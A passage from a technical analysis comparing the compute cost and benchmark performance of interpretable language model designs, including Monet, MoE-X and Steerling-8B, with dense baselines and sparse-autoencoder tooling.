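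Some experts seem to specialise. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues also trained a version on code and removed the experts that it used mainly for Python. The share of Python problems it could solve in 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. This is good evidence that knowledge of Python is concentrated in those experts, but there were tens of thousands of them, and the result doesn't show that each one has a single meaning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested automatic descriptions of individual experts only through examples.

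### Monet uses all its weights for every token

Monet sets most of its experts' routing scores to zero but still does the computation for all of them. Park and colleagues found that the usual ways of distributing experts across chips don't work with 262,144 experts, so their code multiplies each token by all 512 bottom halves, combines the results using the routing scores, and applies all 512 top halves. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each bottom half has 16 neurons, for a total of 8,192. That is four times the model's width, the standard size for an MLP. Active and total parameters are therefore equal, and the experts save no arithmetic over a dense model.

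Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models built like Meta's Llama and trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They describe the models as matched on total parameters, although Monet is 8% to 10% larger at each size. The table gives average scores on eight multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Dense parameters | Monet parameters | Dense score | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
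|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| 3.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 |

The vertical version is at most one point behind. With five worked examples in the prompt, it trails by 0.7 points at the smallest size, 0.8 at the middle size and 1.7 at the largest.

These gaps look larger when converted into inference compute. Interpolating between the dense models' scores suggests that the vertical 4.1-billion-parameter Monet performs like a dense model with about 2.9 billion parameters when the prompt has no worked examples, and 2.7 billion when it does. Monet needs about 1.4 to 1.55 times as many parameters for the same score. At the middle size, the ratio is about 1.3. Both architectures use nearly the same number of FLOPs per parameter, so the ratios also apply to FLOPs per token. The ratios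 are rough, because there was one run of each model and an error of half a point in an average score would change them by 10% to 15%.

Most of Monet's extra parameters are in the routers, which compute the scores. Park and colleagues reduced this overhead by reusing each set of scores for four layers. In the middle-sized model, this cut the extra forward FLOPs from 29% to 8%, and accuracy hardly changed.

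Better software could in principle let Monet read far fewer expert weights when serving one user. dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), the project's code page, counts between 11 and 102 experts with a routing score above 1% for each token in the phrase "City and County of San Francisco". Even 102 experts involve at most 204 of the layer's 1,024 halves, so a program that skipped the rest would read at most a fifth of the expert weights, if dropping the smallest scores did no harm. The page explains how to run Monet on vLLM, a fast inference engine, but gives no speeds. Park and colleagues don't report measured speeds in their main comparison either.

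The same benchmark table includes OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters. After 100 billion training tokens it scored 50.2, above the 1.3-billion-parameter dense model and below the 3.8-billion-parameter one. It seems better than a dense model when the two are matched on active parameters, but worse when they are matched on total parameters. Its training data was different, so the size of either gap means little.

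### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues' MoE-X has only eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They instead tried to make the activations inside the experts sparser by using ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative number into zero, and by sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

Running all eight experts to count their active neurons would use the compute that routing is meant to save, so the router estimates the count. It treats the weights that each neuron applies to a given input as draws from a bell curve, and calculates from this the mean μ and standard deviation s of an expert's neurons before ReLU. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the router picks the experts with the lowest values. With ReLU, about 313 of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts were active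 under ordinary routing, compared with about 166 under the new router.

The team first trained models on records of chess games, where the true position of every piece is known. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, such as a white knight on a particular square. They also measured how well they could reconstruct the whole board from neurons that were right at least 95% of the time.

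| Chess model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary experts (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet scored below the dense model on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's experts share parts and their routing scores depend on one another. The result counts against the idea that adding experts automatically makes their meanings clearer, though it concerns chess facts, which Park and colleagues didn't test.

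Yang and colleagues say they strictly matched active parameters in this comparison. The dense MLP has 4,096 neurons, and MoE-X uses two experts of 2,048 neurons each. But all eight experts have to be in memory. Based on the layer sizes, and excluding embeddings, MoE-X has about 143 million total parameters and the dense model has about 42 million. MoE-X therefore needs about 3.4 times as much memory for these weights.

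The training budgets differed too. The team started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, reasoning that each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens and would otherwise be undertrained. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, not far above the dense model's 0.608. When they gave the dense model the same extra training, it reached 0.674, against 0.840 for MoE-X. MoE-X still scored higher in both comparisons, but by less than in the main table.

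The language experiments didn't match active parameters. The table shows perplexity on OpenWebText, with total parameters for the expert models calculated from their layer sizes.

| Language model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 124 million | 22.83 |
| MoE-X Small | 180 million | 520 million | 19.42 |
| Switch Small | 180 million | 520 million | 18.36 |
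| GPT-2 Medium | 354 million | 354 million | 17.19 |
| MoE-X Medium | 555 million | 1.76 billion | 14.78 |
| Switch Medium | 555 million | 1.76 billion | 15.43 |

The abstract's claim that MoE-X has a better perplexity than GPT-2 is based on comparing MoE-X with 180 million active parameters to GPT-2 with 124 million. Interpolating between the two GPT-2 models gives a perplexity of about 20.6 for a dense model with 180 million parameters, so MoE-X Small's loss would still be about 0.06 nats lower at equal active parameters. At equal total parameters, the dense model does better. GPT-2 Medium has about a third fewer parameters than MoE-X Small, yet its loss is 0.12 nats lower. A phone with room for 520 million parameters should run a dense model, while a server with plenty of memory might do better with MoE-X.

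MoE-X and Switch have the same active and total parameters, so comparing them isolates the effect of the interpretability changes. MoE-X's loss is 0.056 nats higher than Switch's at the small size and 0.043 nats lower at the medium size. On the other three medium-size tests, MoE-X does better on one and worse on two. The changes therefore did not consistently hurt performance.

Yang and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. MoE-X Small did about as well as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and MoE-X Medium did better. They didn't measure how fast the models run. The inactive neurons would let software skip most of the second matrix in each chosen expert, which could save up to nearly half of the experts' arithmetic.

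### Turning sparse activations into speed

A model can have sparse activations without using experts. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) builds sparsity into the transformer to avoid some weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. For example, when an autoencoder fails to find a concept, a researcher can't easily tell whether the language model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it. A TopK language model keeps only the k largest values in the output of each layer and sets the others to zero, so its hidden states replace the autoencoder's features. In a Japanese-language paper on the same design, the team claims that it keeps the model's original capabilities.

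A TopK model stores as many weights as an ordinary model of the same shape. When a value in a layer's output is zero, the corresponding column of the next weight matrix isn't needed for that token, which could save arithmetic and memory traffic. But selecting the k largest values takes time, as OpenAI found with its weight-sparse models. Park and colleagues avoided this step in Monet by estimating a cutoff from statistics of each batch.

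Most measured speedups come from work on efficiency. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2025) presents TEAL, which sets small activations to zero in an already trained model. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, TEAL generated text up to 1.53 times faster with 40% of activations at zero and up to 1.8 times faster with 50%. If time depended only on the number of weights needed, the maximum speedups would be 1.67 and 2 times, so TEAL reaches about 90% of those limits. The same paper reports that an earlier method, Deja Vu, doubled the speed of a 175-billion-parameter model by predicting which neurons would be active. Deja Vu relied on ReLU leaving about 95% of MLP neurons at zero.

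These speedups are closer to the theoretical limit than the speedup Cetin and colleagues measured for a full forward pass. One likely reason is that the speed of generating text for a single user is limited by how fast the chip can read weights, and it doesn't have to read the columns it skips. In a batch, the chip can skip a column only if the matching activation is zero for every token. If half the activations are zero, independently for each token, the chance that a given column can be skipped for all of eight users is 0.4%.

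*Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* points out that most methods make only the activations inside the MLPs sparse, which leaves much of inference dense. It describes how to train models from scratch so that the input to every weight matrix is sparse. An interpretable model with sparse activations might use the same software, but setting half the activations to zero, as TEAL does, is far from enough to make the rest readable.

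### Lifetime cost

Training and inference can be combined into one estimate of the compute a model uses over its lifetime:

lifetime FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_served

where N is the number of active parameters, D_train the number of training tokens and D_served the number of tokens the model processes for users, including their prompts.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two interpretable designs that have 8 billion parameters and reach the same final loss. The baseline for both is an ordinary training run of 1.35 trillion tokens, which takes 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The first design adds 4% to the FLOPs per token in both training and inference, slightly more than the concept module adds at this size. The second needs a 20% longer training run but has no overhead at inference.

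The first design saves 16% of the original training compute, or 1.04 × 10²² FLOPs. It then loses 4% of 16 billion FLOPs, or 640 million, on every token served. Dividing the saving by the loss gives 16.2 trillion tokens. Below that number the first design uses less compute over its lifetime, and above it the second does. In general, for a per-token overhead p and a training extension q, the break-even point is

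D_served = 3 × D_train × (q − p) / p

which doesn't depend on the size of the model. A service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would take more than four years to reach 16.2 trillion, and one that processes a trillion a day would take 16 days.

The same reasoning helps a developer decide how to make up for a higher loss. By the Chinchilla constants, closing a gap of 0.02 nats in a model of this size would take about 42% more parameters or 69% more training tokens. Enlarging the model takes less training compute but more compute for every token served, so training longer uses less compute overall once the model has served about 2.6 trillion tokens.

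The formula counts only FLOPs, so it leaves out the memory needed for unused experts and the cached context. It also treats all served tokens alike. A model can process prompt tokens together, which uses the chip efficiently, but it must generate its answer one token at a time. Two services with equal D_served can therefore need very different numbers of chips.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

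Reasoning models write long intermediate work before they answer, so inference makes up more of their lifetime compute. In the example above, 16.2 trillion tokens make up 81 billion answers of 200 tokens each, ignoring prompts, but only 1.6 billion answers of 10,000 tokens. A small overhead per token thus outweighs a saving in training after far fewer answers. Long answers also enlarge the cache. A 10,000-token answer takes up 3.9 gigabytes in the model with 32 layers and a width of 3,072, so each chip can serve fewer users at once and throughput falls.

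Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For a model with N parameters, each token takes about 2N FLOPs to generate and 6N to learn from, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the model learns from every attempt. If it learns from only one attempt in four, the share rises to 57%. Generation can take an even larger share of the time because it uses chips less efficiently. An interpretable architecture that trains quickly on large batches of existing text but generates slowly would look competitive in a pretraining study and much less competitive in reinforcement learning.

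Models with equal inference cost per token can also differ in inference cost per solved problem. Suppose a dense model solves a type of problem in 50% of attempts and an interpretable model in 45%, and users can check the answers and try again. The dense model needs two attempts on average and the interpretable model needs 2.2. If all attempts are the same length, the interpretable model generates 11% more tokens per solution.

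## Which dense model serves as the baseline

Two studies can use the same budget and still report different penalties because they compare against different dense models. A team can download a public model or train its own, tune it carefully or hardly at all, and add interpretability tools or leave them out. These decisions can change the reported penalty as much as the choice of budget does.

### Public models and twins

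The cleanest baseline is a dense model that the same team trains on the same data with the same methods, leaving out only the interpretability constraint. Any difference in loss then comes from the constraint or from chance. Hewitt and colleagues trained such a baseline for their Backpacks. This is affordable at 124 million parameters, but for an 8-billion-parameter model it would nearly double the cost of training.

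Researchers don't have to train a public model themselves, and its developers had good reason to make it strong. It is also what a user would probably run instead of the interpretable model. But public models differ from the interpretable one in age, data and training methods, so a gap in scores reflects these differences as well as the effect of the interpretability constraint. The same interpretable design can look efficient next to an old public model and wasteful next to a recent one from a richer laboratory.

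### Steerling-8B and its six peers

Steerling-8B is the main example of a model compared with public ones. It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion in mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Training took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs in total. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models, which they say each used roughly 2 to 16 times more compute, and report that its average score is within about 10% of theirs.

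The peers are Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and LLaDA, a diffusion model from Renmin University and Ant Group. The stated multiples in the table come from the web summary by Madsen and colleagues, and the calculated ones use 6 × parameters × tokens, with each model's nominal parameter count.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | FLOPs | Stated multiple of Steerling's compute | Calculated multiple |
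|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 2 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | November 2023 | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | February 2024 | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 4.05 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 | 2.2 |
| LLaDA 8B | February 2025 | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 | 1.5 |

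Every stated multiple is higher than the calculated one. Counting attention as Madsen and colleagues do for Steerling raises Llama 2's multiple only to about 1.2 and Llama 3's to about 11, which isn't enough to explain the difference. The stated multiples would roughly fit if Steerling had used 4.5 × 10²² FLOPs instead of 7.6 × 10²², so they may be based on an older or narrower count of its compute.

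Other published counts are mostly closer to the calculated column. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) has the same figures for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) puts Llama 3 8B at 9.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 12 times Steerling's compute, and OLMo 2 7B at 2.7 times. But it also gives Llama 3.1 8B four times the compute of Llama 3 8B while listing the same size and number of tokens for both, so a multiple from one of these tables is only a rough guide.

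Guide Labs has also changed its wording. Its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), placed the model "within range" of models trained with 2–10 times more compute, or on 2–7 times more data. In June, Madsen and colleagues' technical report raised the upper limit on compute to 16 times and replaced "within range" with a figure of about 10%. Steerling's training data was 1.35 trillion tokens in both accounts, so the new limit reflects a different choice of peers or a different way of counting. The February limit of 10 is closer to the calculated multiple for Llama 3.

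The technical report also claims that Steerling outperforms the models trained at "comparable budgets". These must be Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the only two it beats, but according to the same passage, every peer used at least twice Steerling's compute. The calculation supports calling the budgets comparable, since it shows that Steerling used about 10% less compute than these two models from 2023, not half as much.

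### What the scores contain

Three of the seven tests, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, cover everyday reasoning. The other four are MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-C (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). The last column of the table leaves out GSM8K and MATH.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
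| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling's score is 11% lower, which fits the claim. But the two oldest models pull the average down. Steerling scores 14% below Llama 3 and 23% below OLMo 2.

Without the mathematics tests, Steerling scores below every peer, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek. Its lead over those two on the seven-test average comes from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 before mid-training to 44.4 afterwards. Without that rise, its average would have been about 47.3, below both. The mid-training text included 16 billion tokens from a mathematics collection built for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists the collection's contents, which are mostly synthetic problems but include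 GSM8K's own training questions. Training on these is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but the improvement came from a choice of data that Llama 2's developers could also have made.

The 10% figure also applies only to base models. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling further to follow instructions and compared it with the instruction-following versions of five of the peers on six tests. Steerling averaged 33.6, 26% below the others' average of 45.4. It scored higher than Llama 2 (27.9) and lower than the other four. Differences in the extra training presumably explain some of the wider gap, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the concepts.

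The scores also come from different evaluations. OLMo 2's 79.8 on ARC-C comes from its developers' test suite, while *Scaling with Collapse* gives the same model 64.5. That 15-point difference on one test is more than twice the 6.2 points between Steerling and the peers' overall average. When *Scaling with Collapse* evaluated the models on the same set of tests, OLMo 2 7B still beat Llama 3 8B, 74.1 to 72.0, with about a fifth of the compute. Neither model is interpretable by design, so a large apparent saving in compute can come entirely from newer data and methods.

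### How much newer data could explain

About 84% of Steerling's pretraining text came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a collection of web pages that Nvidia released in late 2024. To build it, the team scored each page for quality with three classifiers and kept the highest-scoring pages (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-CC*). A 12-billion-parameter language model then wrote questions and answers based on those pages. Synthetic text of this kind makes up almost half of the collection.

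Su and colleagues also trained ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformers, all with the same architecture, to compare their web data with earlier collections. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73% from the web collection under test and 27% from a fixed mixture of code, papers, books and other sources, so only the web text differed. The averages below cover the five non-mathematics tests used for Steerling.

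| Model | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 60.5 |
| Transformer, larger FineWeb-Edu | 42.4 | 61.8 |
| Transformer, DCLM | 53.4 | 65.1 |
| Transformer, Nemotron-CC | 53.0 | 65.6 |
| Transformer, Nemotron-CC-HQ | 59.0 | 67.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 61.8 |

Changing the web text changed the average score by 7.1 points, slightly more than the 7.0 points by which Steerling trails its six peers on these tests. Data alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one Madsen and colleagues attribute to interpretability.

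The transformer trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ is Steerling's closest match. It scored 5.8 points higher than Steerling with about 63% of the compute. It also beat Llama 2, which trained on twice as many tokens, by 3.6 points. Newer data is therefore enough to explain how a model with Steerling's budget could compete with Llama 2. Steerling also used that data less effectively than an ordinary transformer did.

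The same transformer could support a claim much like the one in Steerling's abstract. Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, averages 71.1 on the five tests. Their own transformer reached 95% of that score with a fifteenth of the tokens. If an ordinary transformer can come within 5% of a model trained with 15 times more compute, coming within 10% of such models is weak evidence that interpretability sacrifices little performance.

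A gap of 5.8 points is substantial at this level. Su and colleagues trained a similar transformer on 15 trillion tokens, with a different data mix, and it averaged 72.8, only 5.2 points above the 1-trillion-token model. Early gains come faster than later ones, so the 5.8-point gap probably corresponds to less than a 15-fold difference in compute, but it is unlikely to be trivial.

The match between the two models is imperfect. Steerling was trained on more code and mathematics, which barely helps on these five tests, and the two teams may have run the tests with different settings. Su and colleagues also didn't remove test questions that might appear in their training data, though Steerling was trained on the same collection and would have benefited too.

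Filtering seems to matter more than synthetic text. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues replaced half of the repeated copies of high-quality pages with synthetic versions, and the average of ten tests rose from 55.8 to 56.7. On the same tests, the average had ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the web collection. But synthetic text also requires compute that Steerling's total leaves out. Generating the 498 billion synthetic tokens that Steerling used would take a 12-billion-parameter model about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 16% of Steerling's training compute, not counting the compute needed to process the source pages.

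### How much the diffusion backbone could explain

Steerling differs from the Nemotron transformer both in having a concept module and in being a diffusion model, so some of the 5.8-point gap may be unrelated to interpretability.

Estimates of how much compute diffusion language models need vary widely. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, cite earlier work that found masked diffusion models needed 16 times more compute than autoregressive ones to reach the same likelihood. They doubt that this figure applies to practical ability, because diffusion training optimises only a bound on the likelihood, which makes the two kinds of loss hard to compare, and because the earlier experiments stopped at 10²⁰ FLOPs. They trained LLaDA and autoregressive baselines on the same data with up to 10²³ FLOPs, and both performed about equally well across six tests. The 1-billion-parameter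 models also shared an architecture, while the larger pairs differed slightly in size.

These estimates lead to very different conclusions about the concept module. If diffusion needs 16 times the compute, Steerling's budget was equivalent to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for an autoregressive model, and the module would account for little of a 5.8-point gap. If diffusion needs no extra compute, the module and any mistakes in training must account for the whole gap. The scaling sweep included diffusion models with and without concepts, which is the right comparison for separating the two effects, but the published exponents don't give the size of the module's penalty.

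Among the public models, LLaDA has the backbone most similar to Steerling's. Steerling scores 6.4 points higher than LLaDA on ARC-C and 2.3 higher on PIQA, almost the same on HellaSwag, and lower on the other four tests, including 19.5 points lower on MMLU. LLaDA used about 1.5 times as much compute and different data, so this comparison can't isolate the module's effect either.

At least part of the MMLU deficit comes from a mistake in the diffusion recipe. During pretraining, Madsen and colleagues gradually masked more tokens, until they typically left only about a fifth of the input visible. The model's MMLU score peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by roughly a quarter. They later trained two copies of the finished model on 10 billion more tokens. MMLU rose from 29.8 to 41.6 in the copy trained with evenly spread masking rates and fell to 28.0 in the copy trained with heavy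 masking. A better masking schedule from the start might have produced a stronger model with the same concepts.

The diffusion backbone also increases the compute needed for inference. On benchmarks that require written answers, Steerling processes a whole block of 64 positions each time it fills in one token, until the block is full. An autoregressive model that caches its earlier keys and values processes one new position per token. Steerling therefore uses roughly 64 times as much arithmetic to write the same text, a difference that a chart of scores against training FLOPs does not show.

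### Unequal tuning

A twin trained on identical data can still be a poor baseline if one of the two models has better settings. Researchers choose many settings before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size, and bad choices waste compute. Suppose imperfect settings make the interpretable model need w_i times as much compute as it would with ideal ones, and the baseline w_b times as much. If m is the true compute multiplier, a study will measure

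m × w_i / w_b

Suppose a design has a true multiplier of 1.5, meaning it needs 1.5 times the baseline's compute when both are well tuned. If the baseline's settings waste half its compute, the measured multiplier falls to 0.75 and the design seems to save compute. If the design's own settings waste half its compute instead, the measured multiplier rises to 3.

Tuning can unintentionally favour the dense model. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for standard transformers, and a new study's dense baseline benefits from that work. If the study uses the same settings for its interpretable model, that model is trained with choices made for a different architecture. Riggs suspected this had affected his early tensor-transformer results, because his codebase's settings suited softmax attention. Two models can therefore have the same settings but different amounts of tuning.

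An interpretable design also has settings that dense models lack. Madsen and colleagues took Steerling's learning rate, batch size and optimiser from common practice, but they had little earlier work to guide them in choosing the masking schedule, the number of unlabelled concepts and how often to supply correct labels. They tested these choices on models with about 1 billion parameters. The masking schedule that later damaged the full-sized model did slightly better in these tests, so even careful tuning at small scale can favour a setting that harms a larger model.

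An undertuned baseline hides the interpretable model's performance penalty. The best measurements of this effect come from research on optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Since 2023, many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In these papers, as in studies of interpretable architectures, a team compares its own design with a standard one and chooses the settings for both.

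To test the claims, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time, repeating until no change helped. A full search on the largest model would have taken too much compute, so they extrapolated its settings from trends in the best settings for smaller models.

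Much of the optimisers' claimed advantage over AdamW disappeared once AdamW was well tuned. Several of the papers had used a training recipe from GPT-3 for their AdamW baseline, and changing only its learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against the well-tuned baseline, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on small models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

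Wen and colleagues measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. They note that good software can keep the best optimisers' extra computation below 10% per step. An optimiser near that limit would save almost no time at 1.2 billion parameters, because its slower steps would offset a 10% saving in tokens.

With the exponent of 0.060 used earlier, a factor of two from one learning rate corresponds to about 4% of the loss, which is large compared with the penalties that studies of interpretable architectures report. The Backpack's estimated penalty was 3% at equal parameters and the bilinear layer's penalty was 1.2% at equal epochs, so an untuned baseline could have hidden either one completely.

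Wen and colleagues also found that the best settings can differ greatly between similar optimisers. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Fixing it at 0.1 for both would have made Lion look worse than it is. This makes the Guide Labs scaling sweep harder to trust, because it used one learning rate for all sizes and families.

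When loss is measured also matters. The loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so the one that was ahead midway through training sometimes finished behind. A study that counts the batches each architecture needs to reach a given loss, as Riggs's did, can therefore rank them differently from one that trains each model to the end of its own schedule.

Wen and colleagues ranked some optimisers differently from another careful benchmark that appeared at about the same time. They think the main reason is batch size. The other benchmark's most thorough tests used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens on a few GPUs, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens on a larger cluster. Both the best settings and the resulting ranking depend on the hardware.

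A fair study would run a separate search over training settings for each architecture, with the same number of trials over equally wide ranges, and report what each search found. Equal searches still favour the dense model somewhat, because its starting settings are already good. Such searches are rarely feasible at full size. For example, Nie and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model once, without tuning any of its settings.

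### Dense models with interpretation tools

Most comparisons set an interpretable model against a dense one that nobody has tried to interpret. In practice, someone who wants to understand a dense model can add tools to it after training. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, which takes the list of numbers x at one point in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

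z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line computes a strength for every dictionary entry, called a latent, and keeps only the k largest. The second sums the corresponding vectors to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec to make x̂ as close to x as possible. There are far more latents than numbers in x, so each latent may stand for one concept, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. Researchers then label each latent by reading the passages that activate it.

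The approximation is never perfect. To measure the effect of the error, researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and see how much the loss rises. In 2024, an OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

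That is a compute multiplier of 10. With an exponent of 0.060 and no irreducible loss, ten times less compute raises the loss by 15%, so the multiplier does not mean that the model kept 10% of its ability. The result is for an autoencoder at a single point in the model, and replacing the activations at every layer would presumably do more damage.

The factor of 10 applies to GPT-4, a 2023 model that stronger models have since replaced. Later methods have reduced the extra loss from inserting an autoencoder. In 2025, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark closed 30% to 55% of this gap in Gemma 2 models by slightly adjusting the models to work better with existing autoencoders. If the same were possible for GPT-4, the factor would fall from 10 to between about 3 and 5.

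A developer can run the dense model unchanged and use the autoencoder only to inspect it. The model then keeps all its capability, and these multipliers describe how much of its behaviour the explanation leaves out. Users would lose capability only if every prediction had to pass through the autoencoder, for example because a regulator wanted the explanation to account for the whole output.

### The compute spent on tools

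A dense model with interpretability tools also needs compute to train those tools. The largest published figure comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. DeepMind said that training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is around 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly as much as was used to train Steerling-8B.

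Gemma Scope needed most of that compute because it covers every layer of two models and some layers of a third, with several dictionary sizes, so that many researchers can use it. Someone with one model and one purpose would need far less. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents would have about 1.1 billion weights. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take 6.4 billion FLOPs per token, and running the model to produce the activations would take at most another 16 billion per token. The total is about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.3% of Steerling's training compute.

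Training an autoencoder at each of 32 layers would take about 3% if they all used the same pass through the model. The concept module and the labelling of its training text add about 5% to Steerling's compute. The two approaches therefore need similar amounts of extra training compute, and it matters more how much capability each one gives up and what people can do with the result.

### When tools make the comparison fairer

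A bare dense model is the right baseline for measuring how a constraint affects capability. It is also reasonable when a user needs a property that tools added after training can't provide. For example, Steerling's token scores are exact sums of contributions, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations it explains. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that such tools explain a model that was never trained to make the explanation valid.

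For someone deciding whether to build an interpretable model, a dense model with interpretability tools is the fairer baseline, because anyone considering Steerling would usually inspect a dense model too. If an autoencoder on a stronger dense model would answer the same questions, the interpretability constraint adds a penalty with no benefit, even if that penalty is only 3%. A large penalty might be worth accepting if the tools can't answer those questions.

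This comparison requires equal interpretability, and researchers have no common unit for it. All four of Madsen and colleagues' measures depend on the concept module, so nobody can calculate them for an ordinary transformer. For example, the share of Steerling's predictions that comes from concepts, 88%, is a different quantity from the share of GPT-4's performance that remains when its activations pass through an autoencoder. Researchers can compare circuit size across dense and sparse models at equal loss, but circuit size depends on the pruning method. Yang and colleagues came closer to a common test when they scored automatic descriptions of neurons in MoE-X and of latents in GPT-2's autoencoder, though good descriptions of individual neurons or latents don't guarantee an understanding of the whole model.

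Practical tasks offer a better common measure, because a dense model can attempt them with any tool available. Madsen and colleagues tested one such task, steering, which means making a model write about a chosen concept. They tried 72 concepts, and a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low. One steering method strengthened the concept inside Steerling. The other put the concept's name and description in the prompt, which can be used with any language model.

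| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent but the writing worse. After mid-training, which included training to respond to steering, the combined score for steering nearly matched the score for prompting the earlier, weaker model. Prompting needs no concept module, so the results on this task don't show an advantage for Steerling's design over a dense model with a well-written prompt.

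Autoencoders also do poorly on this kind of task. In the 2025 study that introduced the test procedure, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than any internal method they tried, including sparse autoencoders. But steering is only one use of interpretability. Prompting can't reveal which concepts led to an answer or whether the model is relying on something it shouldn't. To test those abilities, researchers could give one team an interpretable model and another a dense model with tools, allow both the same total compute, and compare how many faults planted by someone else each team finds.

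## Which comparison bears on frontier competitiveness

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models available, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The usual argument about whether such a company would build its best model on an interpretable architecture has three steps:

1. A developer has limited money, chips and time.
2. It will therefore adopt an architecture only if the capability it gets for those resources is close to what the best alternative would give it.
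3. So the figure that matters is the total cost of reaching equal capability, on hardware the developer can get, against a well-tuned baseline and at large scale.

If this is right, a comparison at equal parameters or equal tokens matters for the frontier only as far as it predicts that total cost. All three steps seem roughly true, but they don't rule out every architecture with a penalty.

### Limits on money, chips and time

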